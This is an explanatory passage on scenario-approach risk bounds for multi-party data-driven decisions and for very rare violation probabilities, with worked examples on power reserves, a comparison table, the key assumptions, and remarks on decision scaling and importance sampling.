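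*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a harder problem, where the parties' data also determine the decision. Each party i has N_i samples, called scenarios, and a common procedure makes one decision from all of them. For example, it might choose the cheapest plan that satisfies each party's constraint in all of that party's scenarios. The scenario approach finds a policy in this way and uses the same data to certify it, so nobody has to set aside a test sample.

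The bound depends on the number of support scenarios. A scenario is a support scenario if removing it alone would change the decision. In the earlier toy model with 1,000 days, the worst shortage was 30 megawatts, so the reserve needed to cover every day was also 30 megawatts. Removing that day would lower the reserve to 12 megawatts, while removing any other day would change nothing, so the decision has one support scenario. A decision with many support scenarios depends more on the particular days sampled and is more likely to fail on a new day.

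The older approach applies the theory for one party twenty times, with β divided by 20, and adds up the twenty bounds. Garatti and colleagues instead find the combinations of individual risks v_1, …, v_m that are plausible together. In their most practical version, these satisfy

(1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_m) ≥ t.

If each party has N scenarios and there are at most k support scenarios in total, t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

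(β/N) × sum over j from 1 to N − k of [C(N − j, k) / C(N, k)] · t^(−j) = 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A computer can solve this quickly for any number of parties. The largest sum of risks that satisfies the inequality is m(1 − t^(1/m)), which is the joint bound. It rises with m but never exceeds ln(1/t).

In the main example, each party has 1,000 scenarios, β is 10⁻⁵ and there are at most 100 support scenarios. The joint bound is 0.158 for one party and levels off at about 0.172 for many. With about 50 or more parties, the separate bounds add up to more than 1, so their sum guarantees nothing. The sum is this large because even a party with no support scenarios gets an individual bound of about 0.018 when β is divided among 50 parties.

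They also compared the two methods for β = 10⁻⁷ after the numbers of support scenarios were known:

| Parties | Scenarios per party | Support scenarios per party | Sum of separate bounds | Collective bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 4 | 0.216 | 0.0544 |
| 25 | 1,500 | 2 | 0.474 | 0.0637 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 1 | 1.062 | 0.0727 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.907 | 0.0536 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the labels of the last two columns swapped. It lists 1.062 under the collective bound, which by definition can't exceed 1.)

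The whole improvement comes from treating estimation errors collectively. Garatti and colleagues still add up the individual risks to bound the joint risk, as in the ordinary union bound. If the parties' constraints tend to fail on the same days, the true joint risk can be far below the collective bound. Detecting this gap requires evaluating all the constraints on the same runs.

The result depends on several assumptions:

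- **Independent samples.** All scenarios must be independent, both within each party's data and between parties. If the hospital and the factory recorded the same heatwave, their data sets aren't independent. They would have to use different days or separate simulations.
- **A consistent procedure.** New scenarios that the decision already satisfies must leave it unchanged, and a scenario that it violates must change it. A neural network trained by trial and error usually doesn't behave this way, because almost any new data alter it.
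- **Non-degeneracy.** The support scenarios alone must lead to the same decision, except in cases with probability zero. Suppose a jammed gate causes exactly the same worst shortage on two days. Removing either day changes nothing, so neither counts as a support scenario, although together they determine the reserve. Garatti and colleagues expect that later work can drop this assumption, as has already happened for a single party.
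- **Bounded complexity.** To keep the bound nearly constant as parties join, the total number of support scenarios must have a fixed limit. In convex problems, it can't exceed the number of adjustable quantities in the decision. If every new party adds its own adjustable quantities, the limit rises with the number of parties.

A joint bound of 17% is also far above the district's 1%. With 100 support scenarios and β = 10⁻⁵, the same formula requires about 16,000 scenarios from each party to reach 1%. A plan with fewer adjustable quantities would need fewer scenarios.

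### Very small violation probabilities

The direct joint test is practical at ε = 1%, but the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε. With β = 10⁻⁶, the verifier needs about 138,000 clean runs for ε = 0.01% and 13.8 million for ε = 0.0001%, or one in a million. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) gives a target of roughly 0.01% for power shortages on a grid.

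The problem is worse when every sampled day becomes a constraint in the search for a policy. Choi and colleagues calculate that a standard formula requires 7,992 constraints for a risk of 0.1% with 95% confidence, even if the policy has only one adjustable number. (The zero-failure formula, which is exact in that case, gives 2,995, but it too grows with 1/ε.)

Their method, decision scaling, uses a smaller sample and makes each sampled day harsher. For a battery reserve, the solver would find the largest shortage in the small sample and multiply it by a factor s greater than 1. The number of samples then grows only as

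ε^(−1/s^α),

where α describes how quickly extreme values become rare. It is 2 for Gaussian errors and 1 for exponential ones. With Gaussian errors and s = √2, the exponent falls from 1 to ½, so a risk of one in a million needs a sample on the scale of 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. The method also handles joint constraints, by applying the scaling to the worst margin.

The saving depends on knowing α. Suppose the modeller assumes Gaussian shortages, but they actually follow an exponential distribution. If a certain shortage is exceeded on one day in 1,000, a shortage √2 times as large is exceeded on about 57 days in a million, not the one day in a million that the Gaussian assumption predicts. The modeller can estimate α from data, but the estimate relies on the few extreme days in the record. The method also requires the constraints to scale in a regular way for extreme values, as linear and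 quadratic ones do. The uncertainty must also have a suitable density, which rules out cases such as a gate that either works or jams.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only when ε is "sufficiently small", and the theory gives no threshold. For example, Gaussian errors exceed 3.09 standard deviations once in 1,000 times. Multiplying that level by √2 gives 4.37 standard deviations, which is less than the 4.75 exceeded once in a million times. The additional samples needed for confidence may make up this difference, but the operator can't assume they will.

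Importance sampling is another way to study rare failures in simulation, by making them occur more often. If the main line fails on 0.25% of days, the verifier can make it fail on half of the simulated days and correct for this by giving each of those days a weight of 0.005. Choi and colleagues note that such methods often depend on finding a suitable distribution for the problem. A poor choice can also hide danger. If the verifier simulates line faults more often but jammed gates less often, a sample without a breach is weak evidence about the risk from jammed gates.
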